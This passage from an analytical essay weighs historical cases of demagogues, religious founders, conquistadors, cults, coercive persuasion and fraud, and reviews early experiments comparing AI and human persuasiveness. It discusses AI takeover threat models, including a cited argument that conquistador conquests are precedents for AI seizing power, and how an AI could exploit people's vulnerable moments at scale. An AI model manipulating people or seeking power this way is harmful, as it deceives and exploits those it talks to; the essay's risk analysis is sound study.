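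A signal one standard deviation stronger raised the share of people who listened regularly by about 12.1 percentage points and lowered Roosevelt's vote share by 2.4 points. So for every 100 extra regular listeners, Roosevelt lost about 20 votes. Wang estimated that 70.7% of voters would have backed Roosevelt without the broadcasts. Dividing 20 by 70.7 gives a persuasion rate of about 28%. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang compared this with about 11% for Fox News and 6% to 20% for most news media.

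Coughlin's voice and his standing as a priest probably both helped, and the effect was larger among Catholics. Frightened people also wanted someone to explain the Depression. Listeners heard him every week for years, so the figure reflects the effect of long exposure rather than of one speech. Its standard error is about nine percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 46%. Wang had to measure listening with a 1938 poll that asked people whether they had listened regularly before the 1936 election. If the broadcasts also influenced many people who listened only occasionally, the rate among everyone who heard them would be lower.

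Coughlin was much less successful at winning votes for his own side. Roosevelt won the election in a landslide, while William Lemke, the candidate Coughlin supported, got about 2% of the vote. A demagogue who can turn people against a leader may still find it hard to get them to support an alternative, particularly when they think a vote for a small party will be wasted.

Coughlin's influence outlasted his radio programme. Wang found that after Coughlin became more openly antisemitic in the late 1930s, places with better reception were more likely to form a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. Surveys taken after he left the air suggest that many people in these places still held views like his. This is an exception, since the effects of messages usually fade.

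### Radio and killing in Rwanda

In 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the murder of more than half a million people, mostly from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM encouraged the killing. In a 2004 speech quoted by The Journalist's Resource, Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, said that hate media had been instrumental in preparing the genocide.

In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) tried to measure how much radio broadcasts contributed to the Rwandan genocide. Because of Rwanda's hills, some villages could receive the station while others nearby could not. He compared otherwise similar villages with and without reception, using the number of people prosecuted for genocide as a measure of how many took part. He attributed roughly 10% of the violence, or about 51,000 perpetrators, to the broadcasts.

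But the station may have helped people coordinate rather than changed their minds. Yanagizawa-Drott modelled this in a 2012 version of the study. A man who is willing to join an attack may hold back if he expects to be alone. If he knows his neighbours have heard the same broadcast, he may expect them to join him, even if he already believed everything in it. He may also conclude from the broadcast that the authorities won't punish him. Radio could therefore be powerful even if the announcer has little skill.

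The pattern of militia violence suggests that people influenced one another. Yanagizawa-Drott found that broadcasts increased participation in nearby villages as well as in villages with reception, and that the effect on neighbours caused more militia violence than the direct effect. A study that only compared villages with and without radio would have missed much of the effect on neighbours.

Critics question whether reception is a good measure of listening. Many Rwandans didn't own a radio, and those who could receive RTLM might have preferred another station. If people in villages with good reception hardly listened to it, something else about those villages may explain the difference. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed about 200 convicted perpetrators, and most said that pressure from other men in their community, not a broadcast, drew them in. But perpetrators have reasons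 to misreport their motives, and a man recruited by a neighbour may not know that the neighbour had been listening to the radio. Even on Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, about 90% of the violence had other causes.

### What comparisons between places can miss

All of these studies compare places, so they can't detect an effect that is the same everywhere. Suppose Hitler's fame raised the Nazi vote by 10 percentage points in every county, and a visit added one more. The vote would rise by 11 points in visited counties and 10 in the others, and a comparison would show only the one-point difference.

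Selb and Munzert give some reasons to think this did not hide a large effect. Before 1933 Hitler had no access to radio, most of the press was hostile, and few people read the Nazis' national newspaper. But hostile coverage can still make a politician famous. The party also put "Hitler movement" after its name on ballot papers, so people could vote for him without having heard him speak.

The comparisons are also weak evidence of a leader's influence on a small circle. In early 1926 Goebbels sided with party members in northern Germany who wanted a more socialist programme, and his diary records his dismay at a speech in which Hitler rejected it. That April Hitler invited him to Munich, lent him his car and spent hours talking to him. Goebbels left devoted to him, and went on to run his propaganda. Election results would not show this kind of influence, though winning over one such person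 may matter more than winning over a full hall.

Influence of this kind can also depend heavily on the target. Grigori Rasputin, a wandering holy man, gained great influence over the last Russian empress because she believed he could help her son, who had haemophilia. Most people at court distrusted him, and a group of nobles murdered him in 1916. His success shows that a persuader can gain power through a single vulnerable person in the right position, but it isn't evidence that he could have done the same with anyone else.

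Finally, the studies measure what a speech or broadcast added to everything else, not what would have happened to the Nazi Party without Hitler. Another leader might have lost the struggles inside the party, or accepted a minor post in someone else's government. In 1932 Hitler refused to accept any post but chancellor. That took judgement and nerve as much as persuasion, although the broader term "social skill" covers some of it.

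### Early Islam

Founders of religions seem to offer the best evidence that persuasion can have huge effects. According to Alexander, Muhammad was an ordinary merchant who converted first his family and friends and then a city, returned leading an army, and ruled Arabia by the time he died. This follows the traditional account, which Muslim scholars wrote down more than a century later. But Muhammad was not quite an ordinary merchant, since he belonged to Mecca's leading tribe, his first wife was wealthy, and his uncle, who led his clan, protected him when other Meccans turned against him.

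The traditional figures suggest that preaching alone won followers slowly. Muhammad began preaching in about 610. When he fought the Meccans at Badr in 624, he had a little over 300 men, and only about 80 of them had come with him from Mecca. Six years later he marched on Mecca with an army of about 10,000.

In between he had become a political leader. Two tribes in Medina that had been fighting for years accepted him as an outsider who could settle their disputes. He then made alliances, won battles and shared out what his followers captured. Persuasion had helped him gain this position, but Arab tribes could now join him for protection or profit as well as from belief. When he died in 632, many tribes broke away, and his successor Abu Bakr had to fight to bring them back.

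The conquests that followed depended on circumstances as well as faith. The Byzantine and Persian empires had just fought each other for a quarter of a century and were nearly exhausted. By about 650, Arab armies had taken Egypt, Syria, Iraq and most of Iran. Conversion took much longer. The historian Richard Bulliet estimated its pace in Iran by using family trees to see when families began to use Muslim names. He concluded that most Iranians were still not Muslim a century after the conquest and that Muslims became a majority only in the ninth century. The families he studied were mostly those of religious scholars, who may not be typical, but few historians think that mass conversion came quickly.

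*Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* similarly argues that religions in general grow mostly through high birth rates, conquest or official adoption, because adults already have beliefs that compete with the new ones. The post adds that an AI would have an advantage over human prophets, because it is easier to convince people to believe in a god that replies to prayers.

### Mormon growth

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose members are often called Mormons, has left much better records. Joseph Smith founded it in New York State in 1830 with six official members. A mob killed him 14 years later, when the church had about 26,000. It reached a million in 1947 and now reports more than 17 million.

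The sociologist Rodney Stark used the church to show how ordinary growth can produce a world religion. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996) he noted that Mormon membership had grown by an average of 43% per decade over the previous century. He then asked what a similar rate would have done for early Christianity. If a group starts with N₀ members and grows by a fraction g each decade, its size after t decades is:

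N = N₀ × (1 + g)^t

Stark assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40% per decade. That gives 6.3 million in the year 300, about a tenth of the population of the Roman Empire. The rate is equivalent to about 3.4% a year. If births balanced deaths and nobody left, each member would have to bring in one other person about every 29 years. Stark chose his starting number and rate to fit the little that historians know, so the calculation doesn't prove that Christianity grew steadily, but it shows that the growth needed no mass conversions or preachers of superhuman skill.

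A religion's members also win converts through personal ties, not just eloquence. Stark and William Bainbridge examined records from Mormon missionaries in Washington State in the 1970s. About one in 1,000 calls on strangers led to a conversion, compared with about half of the cases in which the missionaries first met someone at the home of a Mormon friend or relative. People who agree to such a meeting are already more interested than a stranger at the door, so the gap exaggerates the effect of friendship. Still, the missionaries had the same training and message in both situations, and a Mormon friend or relative made far more difference than any plausible improvement in the missionaries' speaking could have.

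Compounding makes forecasts very sensitive to the growth rate. In 1984 Stark projected that the church, which had about 4.6 million members in 1980, would have about 64 million in 2080 if it grew by 30% per decade, and 265 million if it grew by 50%. At the end of 2020 it reported 16.7 million, which is between the two projections. But it had grown by only about 18% in the previous ten years, and at that rate it would reach about 45 million by 2080. These totals include many people who have stopped attending. In Brazil the church claimed about 1.1 million members in 2010, but only about a fifth as many people told the census they belonged to it.

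If an AI's converts recruited others, a small advantage in persuasion would compound too. But if the movement grew only as fast as religions whose growth is well recorded, the advantage would take decades to make much difference. For it to grow much faster, converts would have to be able to recruit others within weeks, and the audience would have to take much longer than that to become suspicious.

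### Cortés and Pizarro

Conquest by weapons is less distinct from conquest by words than it seems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued in 2020 that the Spanish and Portuguese conquests are precedents for a takeover by AI. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and brought down the Aztec Empire within two and a half years. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. At about the same time, Afonso de Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

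Kokotajlo pointed out that these men had only a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded, and quarrelled among themselves. Their technology and diplomacy were better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. He concluded that a small group can sometimes take over a large region quickly without being vastly ahead in any one thing.

Cortés could not have succeeded alone. The city-state of Tlaxcala had been at war with the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards at first, then decided they would be useful allies. Cortés communicated through Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke Nahuatl and Maya and later learned Spanish. When the governor of Cuba sent a larger Spanish force to arrest him, Cortés defeated it in a night attack, promised its men gold and won most of them over. When he besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, he had fewer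 than 1,000 Spaniards and many tens of thousands of local allies.

It is unclear how much credit Cortés deserves for the alliance. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall argued that the conquistadors were not exceptional men. Finding local allies, relying on interpreters and seizing the ruler were standard Spanish practices, developed over a generation in the Caribbean. Much of what people believe about Cortés's cunning comes from letters he wrote to the king to justify himself. On this view, the Tlaxcalans were using Cortés against their old enemy at least as much as he was using them, though they could not have known how many more Spaniards would follow.

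Other historians give more weight to technology, including Camilla Townsend, who has argued that steel, horses and ships gave the Spaniards a decisive advantage, and that Indigenous leaders understood this and acted sensibly. Disease mattered too. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, after its people had driven Cortés out with heavy losses, and killed the new emperor and much of the population. It also killed many of the Spaniards' allies. Disease gave Albuquerque no such advantage in the Indian Ocean, where people had lived with the same diseases for centuries, and he took and held ports there but never a large inland empire.

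Pizarro's success depended on a deception. He invited the emperor Atahualpa to a meeting in the town of Cajamarca and hid his men around the square. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother, and he came with thousands of mostly unarmed attendants. The Spaniards killed a great many of them and captured him. He paid an enormous ransom in gold and silver, but they executed him anyway. The trick took little eloquence, and it worked because the Spaniards had seized rulers before and Atahualpa had apparently never heard of such a thing.

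There may be no way to say what share of these conquests was due to persuasion. Suppose Cortés had a 40% chance of success with both steel weapons and local allies, and a 2% chance with only one of them. Taking away either would have reduced his chance by 38 percentage points, so almost the whole result could be credited to either weapons or diplomacy. Each also strengthened the other. The Tlaxcalans, for example, wanted an alliance partly because they had seen how well the Spaniards fought. This complicates the argument that a superintelligence would gain power mainly through technology, because a technological lead can make even an average negotiator much more persuasive.

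### Skill and luck

We remember Hitler and Cortés because they succeeded. Many others tried something similar and failed, and most of them have been forgotten. If 10,000 people try to found a movement and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success regardless of skill, about ten will succeed, and their biographers will probably find something remarkable about each of them.

Accounts from followers have the same problem. In 1934 the sociologist Theodore Abel held an essay competition for Nazi Party members and collected several hundred stories of how they had joined. Some described hearing Hitler as a turning point in their lives. Because only members could enter, the collection leaves out people who heard him, were unimpressed and never joined.

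Repeated success is better evidence of skill. In the example, each of the ten winners would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding again from scratch, so the chance that any of them would do so is only about 1%. Sceptics of superpersuasion point out that famous politicians have rarely repeated their success from scratch. Most of the conquistadors didn't either. Cortés led a disastrous expedition to Honduras in 1524 and never conquered another empire. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca, landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men. He had more soldiers than Pizarro and knew the same methods, but he found no empire to capture and died three years later without conquering anything.

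Napoleon's return from exile in 1815 looks like a strong counterexample. He landed in France on 1 March with about 1,000 men. When royal troops blocked the road near Grenoble, he walked towards them and invited them to shoot their emperor, and they joined him instead. Marshal Ney, who had promised to bring Napoleon back in an iron cage, changed sides a week later. Napoleon reached Paris on 20 March without fighting a battle.

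But many of these soldiers had served under him for years and disliked the new king. A stranger with the same voice and manner would probably have been shot or arrested. Napoleon also tried to persuade the other European powers that he now wanted peace, but they didn't believe him, and they defeated him at Waterloo in June. His return shows how much a leader can get from loyalty he has already earned, but it is much weaker evidence of how well he could have won over people who had no such loyalty.

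Lyndon Johnson is a better example of repeated success. In Robert Caro's biography, Johnson takes control of one institution after another, beginning with student politics at a small Texas college and a club for congressional staff in Washington. He entered the Senate in 1949 and was leading its Democrats four years later. He studied what each senator wanted and feared, and was famous for cornering them one at a time. As president he pushed through the Civil Rights Act of 1964, helped by a large civil rights movement and public grief over John F. Kennedy's murder.

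Johnson was far less impressive with large audiences. He lost his first race for the Senate in 1941 and won the decisive primary in 1948 by only 87 votes, and there is strong evidence of fraud in that primary. In 1968 he withdrew from the race for re-election after the Vietnam War had made him unpopular. His career fits the suggestion that there is more room for skill in private conversation than in speeches, though it is only one case. He also had favours to trade, and trading favours isn't persuasion in the narrow sense.

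Another way to separate leaders' influence from their circumstances is to study what happens when they die unexpectedly. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) examined 57 national leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy, so any unusual change afterwards probably reflects the change of leader. Economic growth shifted more than chance would explain, sometimes up and sometimes down. The effect was clear for autocrats but not for leaders of democracies.

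In a later study (2009), Jones and Olken compared assassination attempts that succeeded with attempts that narrowly failed. Luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In November 1939 a bomb in a Munich beer hall exploded 13 minutes after Hitler had left, because he had cut short his speech to catch a train. Jones and Olken found that countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed.

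Individual leaders can therefore make a large difference to history, but they don't have to be unusually persuasive to do so. An autocrat can ruin an economy by giving bad orders to officials who are afraid to refuse. The studies also cover leaders only once they are in power, so they can't show whether skill or luck put them there.

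## Cults, coercive persuasion and fraud

A cult may have a recruit to itself for weeks, and a prison camp can hold a captive for years, while a politician usually gets a few minutes of a voter's attention. If a skilled manipulator with enough time could win over almost anyone, we should see it in cults and prison camps. For some of these cults and camps, we also know how many people refused. We rarely know how many people refused the founders of famous movements, including Hubbard, who is at the bottom of Alexander's ladder.

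### The Unification Church

The Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon founded the Unification Church in Seoul in 1954. By the 1970s his young Western converts, nicknamed Moonies, were leaving good careers to sell flowers in the street and marrying strangers whom Moon had chosen for them. Many parents concluded that the church had brainwashed their children. Some paid "deprogrammers" tens of thousands of dollars to kidnap their adult sons and daughters and lock them up until they gave up the faith.

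The sociologist Eileen Barker described the Unification Church's techniques as "neither irresistible nor irreversible" in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011). She had spent about two years negotiating access to the church on her own terms, including independent funding and a list of all its British members. She lived in its centres and interviewed a random sample of members, usually for eight hours or more. For *The making of a moonie* (Barker, 1984), she also tracked more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. About 90% of them did not join, 8% were members for more than a week, and fewer than 4% still belonged two years later.

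The rate for people in general must have been much lower, since everyone she tracked had been interested enough to attend. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, describes a survey from the late 1970s that asked just over 1,000 Americans in their late twenties and thirties about a list of famous people. About 97% had heard of Moon, and 1% admired him. She thinks the church never had more than a few thousand members in the West then. It seemed far bigger because members spent so much time in public places. Students in British Columbia told her there were hundreds of Moonies in the province, but there were only four, and it took her two days to find them.

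An American study, *Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980), got similar results. Of the 104 people who began a 21-day series of workshops, 71% dropped out after the first two days and 9% eventually joined the church. Those who joined were no more convinced of its teachings than those who dropped out late, and felt no closer to the group, but they had weaker ties to people outside it. This suggests that having friends and family to go back to kept the late dropouts from joining, although the comparison includes only about nine people who joined.

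Believers in cult "mind control" can reasonably reply that getting almost 4% of workshop guests to give up their former lives for two years is impressive compared with the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies. Only about 1% of the people at those rallies came forward to commit themselves to Christ, and they then went home to their jobs. A low average is also weak evidence of how strongly a group affects the few who join.

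The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued that brainwashing is better understood as a way to keep members, by making it too painful to leave, than as a way to recruit them. That may be true of some groups, but the Unification Church wasn't very good at keeping people either. Most of the joiners in Barker's study left voluntarily within two years. She later found that a large majority of the first children born to members had also left, although the church had been able to influence them all their lives. Deprogrammers who used force to get members out did not do well either. Many of the people they kidnapped went back to the church more committed than before.

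### American prisoners in Korea

Unlike workshop guests, prisoners of war could not go home. The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed American prisoners on their release from Chinese-run camps in 1953, and later used the term "coercive persuasion" for attempts to change the beliefs of people who cannot leave. The Chinese separated officers from their men, rewarded informers so that prisoners stopped trusting one another, and withheld letters from home. Prisoners had to attend political lectures and criticise themselves in front of the group, and those who cooperated often got better treatment.

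Very few American prisoners in the Korean War chose to stay with their captors. Of 7,140 Americans captured, 4,418 returned and 21 refused to go home, according to the website Korean War Educator. About 2,700 died in captivity, so the 21 were 0.3% of those captured and 0.5% of those who survived. According to Rare Historical Photos, 23 had refused at first, but two changed their minds during a 90-day waiting period.

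Refusing to go home is a demanding test of persuasion, and the Chinese had more success with smaller requests. Many prisoners signed peace petitions or recorded broadcasts, and dozens of captured airmen falsely confessed to dropping germ bombs, then withdrew their confessions once they were free. Schein concluded that the Chinese got a good deal of cooperation but converted hardly anyone. Even the 21 who refused to go home were not all converts. Some feared punishment for having informed on other prisoners, and Clarence Adams, a Black soldier from Memphis, wanted to escape racism at home.

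Chinese prisoners held by the other side show how misleading this measure can be. *The Hijacked War*, a history of these prisoners, reports that 14,342 went to Taiwan and 7,110 returned to China, so two-thirds refused to go home. According to HistoryNet, the Communist side held only 359 prisoners who opposed repatriation. The Americans and their allies were surely not more than 100 times as persuasive as the Chinese. Many of the Chinese prisoners had fought for the Nationalists, who by then ruled Taiwan, before the Communists took them into their own army. Anti-Communist prisoners also controlled many of the compounds, and they beat and threatened others to stop them from choosing China.

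The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied a more intense form of pressure, the "thought reform" practiced in China. In Hong Kong in the mid-1950s he interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through it. Many of the Westerners had spent years in prison, where interrogators and cellmates demanded confessions day and night. Most eventually confessed to spying, but only a few still held their captors' views when Lifton met them. He could not interview anyone who had stayed in China, so he may have missed the most complete conversions.

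### Hypnosis and MKUltra

The confessions from Korea led the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to fear that Communist countries had learned to control minds. The agency was already experimenting with hypnosis. In 1954 one of its officers, Morse Allen, hypnotised a secretary and told her to shoot a colleague. She picked up a pistol, not knowing it was unloaded, and pulled the trigger. Allen doubted that this proved much, because she had good reason to trust that an official in a government office would not let her kill anyone.

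Martin Orne and Frederick Evans tested this explanation in 1965. They asked hypnotised people to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid and throw acid at an assistant, with hidden safeguards to prevent injuries. Most obeyed, but so did people who were pretending to be hypnotised, and participants said afterwards that they had assumed the experimenters would keep everyone safe. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that hypnosis can overcome someone's will, though it does show that ordinary people will do alarming things for someone they trust. Gaining that trust may be more useful to a manipulator than hypnosis.

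In 1953 the CIA began a much larger programme called MKUltra, which funded research on drugs, hypnosis and electric shocks. Its staff gave LSD to people without their knowledge. The programme also paid for work by the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron in Montreal, who gave patients repeated electric shocks, kept some of them asleep for weeks and played them the same recorded messages thousands of times. He hoped to erase old patterns of behaviour and replace them with new ones. Many patients lost memories, some permanently, but he never managed to give them new patterns of behaviour.

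Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who ran MKUltra, concluded at the end of his career that its methods affected people too unpredictably to be useful in operations. The evidence is incomplete, because the CIA destroyed most of the files in 1973 and many of the experiments were badly designed. Still, the programme had years of funding and few ethical limits, and the agency would have had little reason to give up a reliable way to control people if it had found one. The programme's failure is evidence against superpersuasion that relies on a trick to bypass a person's judgment altogether, but it is much weaker evidence about what a persuader who understands people well could achieve just by talking to them.

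### Jonestown

On 18 November 1978 more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, a settlement that his church, the Peoples Temple, had built in the jungle of Guyana. Most died from drinking cyanide. About 300 of the dead were children. A tape recorder was running as Jones urged his followers to die, and the recording makes the deaths look like the result of an extraordinarily persuasive speech.

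But Jones had been preparing for years. His followers were thousands of miles from home and a long walk from the nearest town. He held their passports, controlled their letters and talked to them over loudspeakers for much of the day, so they could hardly check anything he told them. They also depended on the settlement for food, shelter and medical care. Many had sold their houses and given the church the money. Leaving would have meant admitting they had wasted it, as well as abandoning relatives who stayed. Jones had also rehearsed the suicide, handing out drinks he said were poisoned and then announcing that it had been a test of loyalty.

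That afternoon Jones's gunmen murdered Leo Ryan, a US congressman who had come to investigate and was leaving with more than a dozen people who wanted to go home. Jones told those who remained that soldiers would come and torture their children. When a woman named Christine Miller argued that they should live, others in the crowd shouted her down. Armed guards stood around the pavilion, and the children took the poison first, which left their parents with little reason to resist. The children could not meaningfully choose to die, and nobody knows how many of the adults would have drunk the poison if they had been free to walk away.

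The people in the pavilion were also the ones who had stayed while others left over the years. Suppose 10,000 people attend a preacher's meetings, and half of those who remain drop out at each of five later stages, such as joining, giving up their savings and moving abroad. About 310 are left, and they may obey almost any order. An outsider who sees only the last stage will credit the preacher with near-total control, although 97% of his audience left. Those who stay also lose money and outside friends at each stage, which makes them more obedient than they were at the start.

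### Rasputin

Rasputin gained his hold on the empress Alexandra through her son's haemophilia, without having to confine or isolate her. Doctors could do little for Alexei, the heir to the throne, and in October 1912 he was so ill that the court prepared to announce his death. Rasputin sent Alexandra a telegram saying that the boy would live and that the doctors should not bother him too much. Alexei soon began to recover. This may have been luck, or rest may have helped the bleeding to stop, but Alexandra took it as proof that God worked through Rasputin.

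Alexandra had what looked like strong evidence that Rasputin could heal her son, and she gained more each time the boy improved after a visit or a prayer. The royal family kept the boy's illness secret, so most Russians did not know why she valued Rasputin and suspected the worst. Even within the family, his influence had limits. In 1914 he begged Tsar Nicholas II not to go to war, and the tsar ignored him. He became most powerful after August 1915, when Nicholas left to command the army and relied more on Alexandra's advice about ministers.

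Rasputin had far less influence over other powerful people than over Empress Alexandra. Politicians denounced him in parliament, and the nobles who murdered him did so partly because of his influence over her.

### Why a fraudster might want to sound implausible

Fraudsters can search for vulnerable people rather than waiting to meet them by chance. In the best-known email fraud, a stranger offers a share of a fortune and then asks for fees to release it. Herley (2012) examined a collection of these emails in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* and found that 51% placed the money in Nigeria and another 34% elsewhere in West Africa. Naming Nigeria seems foolish, because many people associate the country with this fraud.

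Herley's explanation is that the emails are meant to put most people off. Sending them costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to a long correspondence. Let C be the cost of corresponding with someone who never pays, and G the net gain from someone who does. Answering every reply is profitable only if the share of repliers who will pay is greater than:

C / (G + C)

If 1% of repliers will pay, the gain from each payer must be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

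Suppose a fraudster emails a million people, 100 of whom could be talked into paying. Each payer brings in $2,000, and each failure wastes $20 of his time. He can send a plausible email or an absurd one:

| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 10,000 | 500 |
| Repliers who eventually pay | 80 | 50 |
| Gain from those who pay | $160,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of those who don't | $198,400 | $9,000 |
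| Result | $38,400 loss | $91,000 profit |

With the plausible email, the scammer finds more victims but loses money. The absurd email works better because almost everyone who would have become suspicious later never replies.

Herley did not test this against fraudsters' own accounts, and fraudsters may just copy emails that have worked for others. The security blog flyingpenguin, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, objects that victims are not generally gullible. It argues that a scam works by appealing to a particular bias, which can make an otherwise careful person ignore warnings from friends and banks. The economics would be the same under both explanations, but they differ on whether someone who ignores one scam is likely to be safe from others.

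The model also explains why some scammers try hard to seem plausible. Reports of scammers posing as government agencies rose 40% in 2025, according to the US consumer-protection agency, the FTC (2026), partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls. Someone who falls for such a message can pay at once, so the scammer doesn't need a long correspondence and gains nothing by driving people away.

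Herley finds that a fraud's low success rate doesn't show that most people are safe from fraud. He imagines 10,000 frauds, each of which would work on a different 0.01% of the population. Everyone would then be vulnerable to one of them. But the people vulnerable to each fraud would be so hard to identify that the most profitable strategy would catch fewer than 1% of them.

### Madoff and today's long scams

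Bernard Madoff's victims were often wealthy, and some were professional money managers. Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, claimed to earn steady returns of around 10% a year in good markets and bad, but he was paying old investors with money from new ones. When the fraud collapsed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed.

Madoff succeeded by passing the checks that careful people use. He had a distinguished record, he paid out whenever clients asked, and he turned some investors away, which made his fund look like a privilege. Banks and charities treated one another's investments as independent evidence that the fund was sound, although few of them had verified his trades. The analyst Harry Markopolos did the mathematics and repeatedly warned regulators that the returns were impossible. Madoff also selected his clients by discouraging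 those who asked too many questions.

Modern investment scams often combine Madoff's false profits with a false friendship. A scammer sends a text that seems meant for someone else, or makes contact through a dating app, and chats with the target for weeks before mentioning an investment. The target puts in a small amount, sees it grow on a fake website and may be able to withdraw some of it. The scammer then asks for larger amounts. Many of the people sending these messages work from scripts in guarded compounds in South-East Asia, some of them under threat of violence. They regularly persuade people to hand over their life savings, though they are not exceptionally skilled at persuasion.

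The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress, reports fraud losses of $15.9 billion for 2025, about half of them from investment scams. The growth in losses in recent years comes largely from people who lost $100,000 or more. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2026), received 72,984 complaints about investment fraud, with reported losses of $8.6 billion, and 23,159 about romance and similar confidence scams, with reported losses of $929 million. The average loss per complaint was about $118,000 for investment fraud and $40,000 for confidence scams. Of the investment losses, $7.2 billion involved cryptocurrency, according to Gizmodo's *Crypto Investment Scams Were the Most Costly Type of Fraud* (2026). The FBI and FTC totals overlap because the FTC's database includes reports from the FBI.

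These figures leave out most victims. The FTC cites research in which 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. If the same share of investment and romance scam victims reported to the FBI, these scams had about two million victims in 2025, or one American in 170. That estimate is probably too high, since people who lose their savings are more likely to complain than people who lose $50. Nobody knows how many people the scammers contacted, so we can't work out what share of their targets they persuaded.

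### Vulnerable people and vulnerable moments

Much of this evidence fits the hypothesis that manipulation has large effects on a few selected people and small effects on a random person. Madoff's fraud fits it least well, since many of his victims were unusually well equipped to resist. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to choose targets at random and examine the full range of effects, since a small average can hide large effects on a few people.

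The hypothesis alone would not show that persuasion has a low ceiling. Most of the persuaders in these cases had one method and looked for people it worked on. A persuader who could match a method to each person might not need to select anyone. How much this would help depends on whether different methods work on different people, as in the earlier example of combining ten great persuaders. Herley suggests that people who have fallen for one Nigerian scam may be more likely to fall for another that offers to recover their losses, which points to a vulnerable minority. If flyingpenguin is right about particular biases, vulnerability is more widespread.

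Vulnerability can also depend on timing. Someone who would normally ignore a flattering stranger may answer one in the month after a divorce. Suppose 1% of people are vulnerable in any given month. A persuader gains nothing by waiting if they are always the same people, but if each month's 1% is an independent draw from the whole population, about 70% of people will be vulnerable at some point in ten years. Cost prevents a fraudster from staying in touch with everyone for that long, but it is much less of an obstacle for an AI that can talk to everyone individually.

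Cheap conversation would also change Herley's calculation. If each failed correspondence in the example of the two emails cost 20 cents instead of $20, the plausible email would make about $158,000 and the absurd one about $100,000, so the fraudster would no longer have a reason to discourage anyone from replying.

Matching is hard, though. Herley points out that learning to recognise rare victims takes many examples, which are hard to collect because the victims are rare. The interrogators Lifton studied had years to learn what would work on each prisoner, yet they produced far more confessions than lasting converts. But they were trying to convert people they had imprisoned and mistreated, which may be one of the worst ways to win someone over.

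## Experiments that compare AI with human persuaders

Cults and fraudsters mostly win over people who are unusually open to them, so their successes are weak evidence of how well they would persuade a random stranger. An experiment can randomly assign strangers to an AI or a human persuader with the same aim, then compare how persuasive each one is. The first such experiments found little difference, but by 2026 AI was clearly more persuasive than world-class debaters, at least in text.

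### Early results

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. They recruited 25,982 American adults and showed most of them one message about a policy, 150 to 250 words long and written by either a human researcher or one of 24 language models. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. No model did significantly better than the human writers. Claude 3 Opus, one of the most advanced models of the time, was not significantly more persuasive than a model with only 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

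In the simplest curve that the researchers fitted, each doubling of a model's size adds about 0.9 points, so returns diminish but never plateau. A curve that levels off fitted the results somewhat better, and on that curve a model 100 times as large as the biggest ones tested would gain only another 1.25 points. Gains probably level off because much of the early improvement comes from fixing small models' tendency to write incoherently or wander off the subject. Once a model reliably writes a clear message on the right side of the issue, it can't improve further in that respect.

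Other researchers tested conversations, which let the persuader answer objections. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate GPT-4 or another person briefly online. In half of the conditions, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, job status and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a human who lacked them. Put another way, when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Humans who received the details did no better than humans who didn't, and GPT-4 had no significant advantage over humans without them.

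This is the best early evidence that AI might use knowledge of a person better than people do. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage, so its advantage didn't come from writing more. But the true increase in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%, and larger studies have since found that personal details help very little.

In another 2025 experiment, by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, persuaders chatted with people taking a quiz and tried to steer them towards particular answers, some of them wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded more often than human persuaders who could earn a bonus for doing well. These humans were online workers, not professional persuaders.

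*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies available by May 2025, including the last two. On average, AI and humans differed in persuasiveness by 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, that is half a point.

However, the average combines very different comparisons. Five of the 12 used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were much weaker than later models, and seven used single messages instead of conversations. Hölbling and colleagues attributed about three-quarters of the variation between the results to real differences rather than chance, but they had too few studies to establish which differences mattered.

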